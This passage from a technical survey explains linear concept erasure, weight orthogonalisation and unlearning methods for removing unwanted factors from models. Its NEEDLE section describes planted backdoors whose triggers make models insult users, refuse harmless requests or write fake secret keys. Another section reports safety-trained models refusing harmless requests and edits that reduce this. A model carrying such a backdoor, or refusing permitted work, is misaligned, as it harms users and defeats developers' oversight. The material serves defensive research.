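The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, if one class has the values −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but a threshold at zero still classifies four of the six points correctly. A classifier trained in the usual way, with a convex loss, would not find this threshold, because its best weight is zero.

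Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the concept's label. An edit of the form $x \mapsto Px + b$ therefore achieves guardedness exactly when $Pa = 0$, where $a$ is the covariance between the activations and the label (the *cross-covariance*). This condition fixes what $P$ must delete but leaves open where the edited activations end up. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses that freedom to make the average squared change as small as possible:

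$$x' = x - W^{+} Q\, W (x - m)$$

In this formula, $W$ is a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and $W^{+}$ reverses it. $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened cross-covariance. LEACE thus whitens the activation, finds the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a single two-class concept, with covariance matrix $S$ (assumed invertible), the formula becomes

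$$x' = x - a\,\frac{a \cdot S^{-1}(x - m)}{a \cdot S^{-1} a}$$

The two-coordinate example from INLP has

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}a = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

Let $m = 0$ and $x = (3, 1)$. The numerator is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{5}{3}$ and the denominator is $\tfrac{2}{3}$, so LEACE subtracts 2.5 from the first coordinate and gives $(0.5, 1)$. Orthogonal projection along $a$ subtracts 3 and gives $(0, 1)$.

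LEACE leaves 0.5 in the first coordinate, the only one that covaries with the concept. This value is half the second coordinate, which is the best guess of the first coordinate given the second. The second coordinate doesn't covary with the concept, so the remaining value doesn't either. Across all activations, the average squared change is 1.5 for LEACE and 2 for orthogonal projection. LEACE is an *oblique* projection because it sets the reading along $S^{-1}a$ to zero by moving the activation along $a$.

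LEACE's smaller edit does less harm in practice. In tests by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, BERT predicted 86.8%, 71.0% and 90.2% of words correctly after LEACE, more than after mean projection in all three cases. But LEACE doesn't solve the overlap problem, because a feature read along $w$ still loses an amount proportional to $w \cdot a$. Either method will therefore damage a feature very close to $a$.

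Oblique projection can also make activations longer, which orthogonal projection never does. In the example, LEACE turns $(0, 2)$ into $(1, 2)$. In early experiments by Belrose and colleagues, activations at some layers grew without limit and the model's output broke down. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance. The mixture still ensures guardedness because both matrices map $a$ to zero.

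Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and tested a classifier of professions. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. So despite the theorem, a linear classifier still treated men and women in the same profession differently.

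### Scrubbing a concept from every layer

Later layers can recompute a concept that was erased at one layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so the method fits the edits one layer at a time, from first to last, using activations computed with all earlier edits applied.

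They scrubbed parts of speech from seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the edits and about four million more to test them. They compared LEACE with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which deletes the same directions by orthogonal projection, and with the deletion of random subspaces of equal rank. The table shows the prediction error in bits per byte of text, for which lower is better:

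| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model. Both methods remove the same linear information about parts of speech, so the extra damage must come from the unnecessary part of SAL's edit. A researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on that information.

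Even with LEACE, three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a predictor that knows only how common each token is and ignores the context, which scores 2.66 on the Pythia data. Minimising the change to the activations at each layer evidently does not guarantee a small change to the output. The random control is also weak, since it matches the rank of the deleted subspace but not the variance along it. Parts of speech are an extreme test because almost every prediction depends on them, and Belrose and colleagues say that researchers still need to try scrubbing much narrower concepts. The factors that developers want to remove from fine-tuned models are usually narrower, so these figures probably overstate the damage to expect.

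### Keeping the covariance with the task

LEACE treats all changes to the activations alike, whether or not the task depends on what changes. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLICE (also SPLINCE), finds the smallest edit that satisfies

$$Pa = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad Pt = t$$

where $t$ is the covariance between the activations and the label of the task. The edit deletes the covariance with the concept and leaves the covariance with the task exactly as it was. This is possible as long as $a$ and $t$ do not point the same way.

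Suppose that the task covariance in the running example is $t = (1, 1)$. SPLICE then turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, 1)$ and leaves $t$ unchanged, whereas orthogonal projection would reduce $t$ to $(0, 1)$ and LEACE would reduce it to $(0.5, 1)$. SPLICE changes the activations more than LEACE does, with an average squared change of 2 in this example, compared with 1.5.

The extra condition makes no difference if the developer retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues prove that the retrained classifier makes the same predictions after any projection that deletes the same directions, because an invertible linear map converts the activations edited by one such projection into those edited by another. SPLICE can help only if the retraining includes regularisation or if the layers that take the activations as input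 stay fixed, as they normally do in a language model.

SPLICE was tested on Bias in Bios, the biography dataset that Belrose and colleagues also used. In one experiment, BERT was fine-tuned to recognise professors, using training data that varied in how strongly being a professor was associated with gender. When 90% of the men and 10% of the women in the training data were professors, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the task covariance and SAL kept 0.1%. After retraining with regularisation, SPLICE was more accurate than both on test data without the association, and its lead grew as the association in the training data became stronger.

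On the full dataset, with all 28 professions, SPLICE had no clear advantage over LEACE:

| Edit | Accuracy, classifier unchanged | Gender gap | Accuracy, classifier retrained | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

The gap is again the difference in how often the classifier recognises men's and women's professions, here in percentage points. All three methods reduced it only slightly, so SPLICE seems worthwhile mainly when the task and the concept are strongly associated.

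In language models, SPLICE can preserve one kind of gender information while removing another. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of Llama 2 7B to remove stereotypes about professions, such as that plumbers are men, and to keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. SPLICE, SAL and LEACE all removed the model's reliance on stereotypes. Before editing, a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This factor fell to 5.9 after SAL and 12.1 after LEACE but rose to 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE amplified the factual signal. When they applied SPLICE to more layers, the model became less accurate on a test of pronoun references.

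### Nonlinear classifiers

Two classes can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. If one class is split evenly between −1 and 1 and the other lies at 0, both means are zero, but a classifier based on distance from zero separates them perfectly. Transformer layers are nonlinear, so they can in principle use this kind of information.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks to recover erased concepts. On a dataset of tweets, the networks identified whether the writer used African-American or Standard American English with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it, where chance is 50%. On Bias in Bios, their accuracy in predicting gender fell only from 99.4% to 98.6%. LEACE provably prevents linear probes from recovering a concept, but a developer who concludes from a failed linear probe that the concept is gone will usually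 be wrong.

Nonlinear erasers try to make the whole distributions of the classes match, and not only their means. LEOPARD, the method that Saillenfest and Lemberger propose, searches for an orthogonal projection that minimises a statistical distance between the classes after the edit. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. It works better after a first pass with an orthogonal version of LEACE, which removes the linear signal. Two older methods, FaRM and KRaM, train a neural network to transform the activations instead. The results on Bias in Bios show the cost:

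| Edit | Dimensions left | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so the last three edits come close to full erasure. They also reduce accuracy on the task by 14 to 29 percentage points. On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM both reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Sentiment is balanced across dialects in that dataset, but in the biographies gender helps predict profession, so much of the accuracy loss there is probably unavoidable for any method that erases gender this thoroughly.

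### Concepts that remain readable within a task class

Linear guardedness is defined by comparing the concept's classes across the whole dataset. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that satisfying this criterion can force the concept to remain readable among examples with the same task label.

Suppose that half of a set of biographies describe nurses, and that women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the others. A linear score for "nurse" averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2, because more of the women are nurses. Guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. If nurses are still to score 1 point higher than non-nurses of the same gender, erasing the overall gender difference makes women score 0.6 lower than men in the same profession.

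In general, the covariance between activations and a concept has three parts:

$$a = (1 - q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1 - q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $q$ is the share of examples in task class 1, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the covariances with the concept within each task class, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the shares of each class that have the concept, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the classes' mean activations. An eraser such as LEACE sets $a$ to zero. If the task and the concept are associated and the activations still carry a linear signal for the task, the last term is not zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ can't both be zero. The argument also applies to SPLICE, which is designed to preserve the task signal. It may also explain why the gender gap widened when Belrose and colleagues retrained their classifier of professions.

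He and colleagues tested this on image models, using 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, where 0.5 is chance. Among images with the same diagnosis, LEACE lowered the score of their strongest attack from 0.870 to 0.771 and that of a linear attack from 0.822 to 0.606. A linear probe for the tube, trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, scored exactly 0.5, so the erasure would have passed the standard check. The theorem guarantees that score on the fitting data, so it isn't evidence about new data.

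LEACE also made a collapsed lung harder to detect with a linear classifier, whose score fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The score of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information was still there in nonlinear form.

He and colleagues propose an alternative, task-conditional LEACE, which deletes $c_0$ and $c_1$ but keeps the association between the task and the concept. It needs examples labelled for both the task and the concept. On the X-rays, it raised the linear classifier's score for the diagnosis to 0.865, while the strongest attack within a diagnosis scored 0.767, about the same as after LEACE. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, it clearly helped only when the two attributes were strongly associated. It suits cases like the biography classifier, where the developer wants equal treatment within each profession and accepts that men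 and women have different jobs. It still does not protect against nonlinear classifiers, and He and colleagues do not provide a nonlinear eraser that works within task classes.

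## Writing the removal into the weights while protecting other behaviour

Because projection is linear, a developer can build it into a model's weight matrices. The edited model then needs no extra computation, and everyone who downloads it gets the edit. The developer can also protect chosen behaviours that overlap with the unwanted factor, but removing the factor completely then takes a larger change to the activations.

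### Weight orthogonalisation

Each layer of a transformer has two parts that write to the residual stream: attention and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both end in an output matrix $W$, which turns an internal vector $z$ into the contribution $Wz$ that the layer adds to the stream. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, show how to move the projection into this matrix. Deleting the component of the contribution along a unit vector $d$ gives

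$$Wz - d\,(d \cdot Wz) = \big(W - d\,(d \cdot W)\big)\,z$$

where $d \cdot W$ is the row of dot products between $d$ and the columns of $W$. Replacing $W$ with

$$W' = W - d\,(d \cdot W)$$

therefore has the same effect as projecting the contribution on every input. The edit deletes the component along $d$ from each column, so the new matrix can't write along $d$ at all. This is *weight orthogonalisation*.

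To keep $d$ out of the whole stream, the developer must edit every matrix that writes to the stream. These are typically the token embedding, which supplies the starting vectors, and the attention and MLP output matrices of every layer. If the developer edits only some layers, the stream still contains whatever the others write along $d$. The equivalence also assumes that the layer adds $Wz$ directly to the stream. Qwen models do this, but Gemma models normalise the output first, which can bring back a small component along $d$.

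A developer who wants to weaken a behaviour without deleting it can subtract only a fraction $a$ of the component:

$$W' = W - a\,d\,(d \cdot W)$$

With $a = 0.5$, the matrix writes half as much along $d$ as before. A negative $a$ strengthens the direction. Glass and colleagues used this to make five models answer more briefly, and the average length of their short summaries fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. They chose a separate strength for each layer because doubling the component in every layer had produced degenerate text in early tests.

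Another common edit subtracts a constant multiple of $d$ from the activation, $h' = h - c\,d$. No change to $W$ can reproduce this, because a matrix always maps $z = 0$ to zero, and the edit requires the result to be $-c\,d$. A bias vector (a constant that some models add after the matrix) could supply the offset, but many current language models have no biases there. If a harmless input produces an activation with no component along $d$, projection leaves that activation unchanged, while the constant offset still pushes it backwards along $d$.

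### Protecting a direction that overlaps

Plain weight orthogonalisation does the same damage to overlapping features as projection. To protect the wanted direction $w = (1, 0)$ in the earlier example, where $d = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $h = (3, 1)$, the developer first subtracts from $d$ the part that lies along $w$:

$$u = d - (w \cdot d)\,w = (0.8, 0.6) - (0.8, 0) = (0, 0.6)$$

Since $u$ is at right angles to $w$, moving an activation along $u$ doesn't change the protected reading. The developer can then delete only the component along $u$, which leaves part of the unwanted factor in place. Alternatively, the developer can move along $u$ until the whole reading along $d$ is zero:

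$$h' = h - \frac{u\,(d \cdot h)}{\lVert u \rVert^2} = (3, 1) - \frac{(0, 0.6) \times 3}{0.36} = (3, -4)$$

| Edit | Result | Unwanted reading | Protected reading | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Delete $d$ | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Delete only $u$ | (3, 0) | 2.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Delete $d$ by moving along $u$ | (3, −4) | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The last edit meets both conditions, but it moves the activation by 5 instead of 3. It changes the second coordinate from 1 to −4, which damages any feature that depends on that coordinate.

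If the overlap between the two directions is $c = w \cdot d$, the distance moved is

$$\frac{|d \cdot h|}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

The denominator is how much a step of length one along $u$ lowers the unwanted reading. It is 0.6 in this example, so lowering the reading by 3 takes a move of length 5. As $d$ and $w$ get closer, each step lowers the reading less, so the edit has to move activations further. It moves them 15% further than plain removal at an overlap of 0.5, and 3.2 times as far at 0.95. If the directions coincide, $u$ is zero and no edit can remove one while keeping the other.

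### NEEDLE: removing a backdoor and keeping refusals

Kim and colleagues used the last of these edits in NEEDLE (October 2026), a method for removing backdoors. They planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Each trigger was either a nonsense word or a sentence giving the current year, and it made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or write a fake secret key into code.

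The backdoor directions overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. For the insult backdoor, the cosine with the main refusal direction was only 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen, averaged over the edited layers. The cosine with a subspace of four refusal directions was 0.40 and 0.59, compared with about 0.04 for a random direction in models of this width. Adding up to six more refusal directions raised the overlap by at most 0.11, so Kim and colleagues protected four.

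With the four refusal directions as the columns of a matrix $R$, the edit is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(d \cdot W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = d - R R^{\top} d$$

This keeps what each matrix writes along the refusal directions for a given $z$. But editing one layer changes the inputs of the next, so its $z$ changes and the refusal readings drift anyway. NEEDLE corrects the drift one layer at a time:

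1. Before any editing, compute the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace at each layer. The backdoor direction comes from 100 prompts with and without the trigger.
2. Starting at layer 12, apply the protected edit to the attention and MLP output matrices.
3. Run the partly edited model and measure how far its refusal readings have drifted from those of the unedited model.
4. Fit a small linear correction to the MLP output matrix that cancels the drift without writing along the backdoor direction. Then move to the next layer, up to layer 34.

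How well the removal works depends heavily on which tokens are used to estimate the backdoor direction. NEEDLE averages over the whole response. When Kim and colleagues instead used only the last token of the prompt and removed the direction without protection, the insult backdoor in Gemma still succeeded every time. Using only the first token of the response left a success rate of 78.5%, compared with 5.5% for the whole response.

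They tested each part of the method on the insult backdoor in Gemma, triggered by the nonsense word:

| Edit | Attack success | Rise in harmful responses (points) | Capability loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.5% | 14.01 | 0.26% | 0.04 |
| One refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.62 | 0.67% | 0.04 |
| Four protected, no correction | 2.0% | 6.70 | −0.31% | 0.04 |
| Full NEEDLE, layers 12–34 | 3.0% | 5.83 | 0.21% | 0.05 |
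| Full NEEDLE, layers 1–22 | 0.0% | 2.48 | 3.45% | 0.21 |
| Full NEEDLE, all layers | 0.0% | 2.08 | 4.05% | 0.22 |

Capability loss is the average relative drop on standard benchmarks, so negative values are gains. Protecting the refusal subspace accounts for most of the improvement in safety. The correction adds only 0.87 points, or about seven of the 749 harmful test prompts, which could be chance. Editing the early layers as well removes the backdoor completely and preserves refusals better, but it causes a capability loss of about 4% and moves the model's output four times as far.

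After the backdoor training, this Gemma model already gave harmful responses to 47.5% of the harmful prompts, and NEEDLE raised this to 53.4%. The side effects were smaller in models whose backdoor training also included 1,500 ordinary examples, some of them proper refusals. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, NEEDLE lowered attack success from 100% to 0.5% with no rise in harmful responses. In two 4-billion-parameter models that had acquired the backdoor through full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, removing one direction per layer was still enough to lower attack success to 5% and 2%. Harmful responses in these two models rose by 1.3 and 2.5 points.

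### Comparison with fine-tuning defences

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four defences that train the model further. *Clean fine-tuning* uses 100 ordinary examples. *Overwriting* uses the same examples with the trigger inserted into each prompt, so that the model learns to ignore it. *CROW* penalises abrupt changes in activations between successive layers, and *BD-VAX* weakens components that it identifies by planting other backdoors in copies of the model. The averages over six backdoors were:

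| Defence | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Capability loss, Gemma | Capability loss, Qwen | KL, Gemma | KL, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | 99.08% | – | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.48% | 0.72% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | 65.42% | −0.77% | −2.00% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Overwriting | 29.42% | 29.58% | −0.70% | −1.90% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00% | 63.25% | 14.80% | 4.49% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
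| BD-VAX | 37.58% | 27.75% | −1.64% | −3.89% | 0.73 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE removed the backdoors most reliably and changed the output on ordinary prompts least. Kim and colleagues measured this change as KL divergence from the backdoored model, so a defence that repairs damage from the backdoor training scores worse on this measure than one that leaves the damage in place. Three of the four fine-tuning defences improved the benchmark scores.

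Overwriting is the fairest comparison with NEEDLE because both methods need to know the trigger. On the insult backdoors, overwriting did slightly better than NEEDLE, with attack success of 0 to 1%, and it matched or improved the models' benchmark scores. On the code backdoors, it left attack success between 84% and 91.5%, while NEEDLE reduced it to zero. But these backdoors responded only to coding requests, and the overwriting examples were general instructions, whereas NEEDLE used coding prompts to estimate its direction. Overwriting might have done much better with coding examples, so the size of NEEDLE's lead on these attacks is uncertain.

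The effect on safety also varied widely between attacks. On average, harmful responses rose by 3.95 points in Gemma and fell by 3.74 points in Qwen. The fall in Qwen was due to a single backdoor, for which harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. For the other five backdoors, they rose by 1.2 points on average.

### When the backdoor's output is a refusal

NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests. Attacks still succeeded 11.5% and 15.5% of the time for the two triggers in Qwen, and 0% and 6.5% in Gemma. With these backdoors, responses with and without the trigger differ mostly in whether the model refuses or complies, a distinction the method is supposed to preserve. This difference had an overlap with the refusal subspace of 0.62 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen. At 0.86, a protected edit has to move activations almost twice as far as plain removal.

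Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the estimate. Like Nadaf, they kept the answer the same on both sides of the contrast. They paired the model's normal answer with each prompt, both with and without the trigger, so the contrast reflected the trigger more than the refusal. Overwriting removed these backdoors almost completely (0.5%), but harmful responses rose by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE.

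NEEDLE requires a known trigger, so it depends on a separate method for finding triggers, and an error in that method would carry over to the direction. All the test backdoors were synthetic, with a fixed trigger and output. Kim and colleagues did not test shortcuts that arise without an attacker, or whether further training could restore a removed backdoor. The evidence is worse for character traits, because Nadaf's weight edits did not remove the disposition from misaligned models.

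### Reducing false refusals

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these false refusals from five chat models while keeping the justified ones. They computed a false-refusal direction as the difference in means between harmless requests the model tended to refuse and ordinary harmless requests.

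Removing the whole false-refusal direction also removed many justified refusals. In Llama 2 7B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. The researchers therefore subtracted the part of this direction that lay along the direction for justified refusals and removed only the rest. This is the "delete only $u$" edit from the example. Compliance with harmful requests was then 3.1%, while compliance with harmless requests from a difficult test set rose from 14.8% to 65.6%. They also discarded candidate directions whose removal changed the first token's probabilities too much, as measured by KL divergence.

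The improvement varied between models:

| Model | Harmless requests answered, before | After | Harmful requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% | 74.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 47.6% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% | 65.6% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% | 26.7% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% | 30.5% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The figures for harmful requests in this table come from a trained classifier, while the earlier ones came from a keyword search, so the numbers for Llama 2 7B differ slightly. The rise from 1.6% to 5.4% is about five more of 128 test requests. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than one point in every model.

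This edit is gentler than NEEDLE's because it leaves the shared part of the two directions alone, but for the same reason it can't remove all false refusals. After the edit, Llama 2 7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. The developer can protect justified refusals less strictly by subtracting only part of the overlap. The model then answers more borderline questions, but most of the models tested also complied with more harmful requests.

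### ProFS: projecting out toxicity

The protected direction need not represent a behaviour. ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), the method that Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) propose in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, protects the average activation on ordinary text, which mostly represents very common words and punctuation. Using pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, ProFS works as follows:

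1. Subtract the activation of the non-toxic sentence from that of its toxic partner.
2. Delete from each difference the component along the average non-toxic activation.
3. Find the few perpendicular directions that account for most of what remains, using singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis.
4. Orthogonalise the MLP output matrices against this subspace, from a middle layer upwards.

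In GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, but the third and fourth to topics such as news and politics. Because removing too many directions can delete wanted content, the researchers removed only two from GPT-2, though they removed ten from larger models.

They compared ProFS, using 500 pairs of sentences, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to favour one text in each pair, using 2,000 pairs. They measured toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

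| Model | Toxicity, original | After DPO | After ProFS | Perplexity, original | After ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.00% | 36.36% | 26.83% | 29.70 | 32.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45% | 36.42% | 30.40% | 7.49 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45% | 23.96% | 26.03% | 8.22 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47% | 45.31% | 43.49% | 14.67 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31% | 43.67% | 37.36% | 13.24 | 14.53 |

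ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in four of the five models, but more than half of the toxicity remained in every model. Perplexity rose by 7 to 10% in four models. Average accuracy on seven other tasks, measured in the four larger models, fell by at most 0.64 points.

Protecting the average activation was essential. Without this step, GPT-2's toxicity fell much further, to 9.91%, but its perplexity rose to 94.89 and it wrote nonsense. A developer measuring only toxicity would have missed this damage and chosen the wrong model.

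ProFS also worked almost as well when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half the pairs. Swapping a pair's labels changes its difference vector from $d$ to $-d$, and projection removes the same component for both. Preference training lacks this protection because a wrong label teaches the model to favour the toxic sentence.

### Subtracting a weight difference

A developer can also remove a behaviour without finding a direction in the activations. *Task arithmetic* fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour and subtracts the resulting change in the weights, called a *task vector*:

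$$\tau = \theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda \tau$$

Here $\theta$ is all the model's weights, $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ is the copy's weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports that subtracting a toxicity vector from GPT-2 Large lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. Subtracting a random vector had little effect on either. Training the model directly to make toxic text less likely made its predictions of ordinary text unacceptably worse.

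Subtracting a weight change is different from removing a direction. Suppose that training on the unwanted behaviour changes one output matrix by $b\,a^{\top}$, as a rank-1 adapter would. The change adds $b\,(a \cdot z)$ to the residual stream, so it writes along $b$ whenever the internal vector $z$ contains the pattern $a$. Subtracting the change removes only this term, and the rest of the matrix can still write along $b$. Weight orthogonalisation against $b$ removes everything that the matrix writes along $b$, including what it learned before fine-tuning.

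Subtraction can therefore spare other capabilities that use the same direction, but it can also miss mechanisms behind the unwanted behaviour that existed before fine-tuning. This is a concern for emergent misalignment, where at least part of the direction seems to exist before the harmful fine-tuning. The strength of subtraction also needs more care, because subtracting a task vector twice doubles the change and may push the model too far the other way, while projecting out a direction twice has the same effect as doing it once.

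In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) removed backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on 2,000 more images with the trigger and the attacker's label, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the backdoored model. Across three datasets and three kinds of trigger, attack success fell from over 91% to under 2%, and the models kept about 96% of their accuracy on clean images.

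That figure understates the loss, because the models could already classify many of the images before fine-tuning. In the worst case, fine-tuning on ImageNet had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 67.2%, and removing the backdoor lowered it to 63.9%. The edit erased 44% of the gain from fine-tuning. In the other eight cases, it erased between 4% and 29%. Unlike NEEDLE, the method also has a version for unknown triggers, which first reconstructs a substitute trigger from the model. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that it removed backdoors while preserving over 90% of clean accuracy.

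*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concludes that subtraction should work in theory when the unwanted task is unrelated to the tasks to be kept, or contradicts them. Subtraction is harder when the tasks share content. For example, a copy trained to write toxic text also learns grammar, so subtracting everything it learned can make the model worse at writing in general. Contrastive weight steering, a method from 2025, fine-tunes two copies, one on the unwanted behaviour and one on its opposite, and subtracts the difference between them. Whatever both copies learned in the same way cancels out, as shared content does in a difference in means.

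*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) tries to protect other abilities by comparing task vectors from several datasets. At each layer, the method finds the directions in which all the task vectors change the layer's output. It treats the part of each vector along these directions as shared and the rest as unique. Subtracting a whole toxicity vector lowered a language model's scores on general knowledge and reasoning. Subtracting only the unique part reduced toxicity by 47% on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic text, while preserving performance on general knowledge. The method can protect only abilities that appear in the other task vectors, so the developer has to choose in advance which abilities to include.

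## Targeted unlearning: training the factor out

Projection needs a direction or a small subspace, but often a developer has only examples, such as a few hundred sentences stating facts that the model should not know, and the knowledge behind them is spread across many weights. *Unlearning* trains the model further on these examples, the *forget set*, until it loses the knowledge or behaviour. Most methods also train on a *retain set*, which is text on which the model should behave as before.

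Training can also confine a change largely to certain inputs. Projection removes a direction from every activation, whereas training can change how the model processes the forget set and leave that direction in use elsewhere. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first added a vector for truthfulness to the activations of two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Mistral, at inference time. Accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, either stayed the same or fell along with general knowledge. They then trained the models to shift their activations along the same vector only on hazardous text. Accuracy on WMDP fell from about 55% to 28% and 25%, close to random guessing, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 3.5 and 6.6 points.

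### Gradient ascent with a retain term

Ideally, unlearning produces the model that the developer would have obtained by training without the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses this retrained model as its standard of comparison. Since retraining usually takes too much compute, unlearning methods are designed to approximate the retrained model.

The simplest approximation runs training backwards. Ordinary training makes the correct answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ more probable, and *gradient ascent* makes it less probable. Adding an ordinary training term for the retain set gives the loss

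$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer and $\lambda$ is the weight of the retain term. Minimising $L$ pushes down the probability of the forget-set answers and holds up the probability of the retain-set answers.

The first term has no minimum, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. In a simple classifier, the push on an answer's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the answer's current probability. The push fades in ordinary training as $p$ rises towards 1, but it grows in gradient ascent as $p$ falls towards 0, so it is strongest on answers the model has already forgotten.

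When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain term, the model's performance on other tasks quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish, a failure they call *catastrophic collapse*. Its behaviour on the forget set briefly approached that of a model retrained without that data, then moved away again, because a model that has never seen a text can still write sensibly about it.

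### Negative preference optimisation

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) fixes the size of the push. It is a version of DPO, the preference training that ProFS competed with, that uses only rejected answers. Let $r$ be the answer's probability now divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss is

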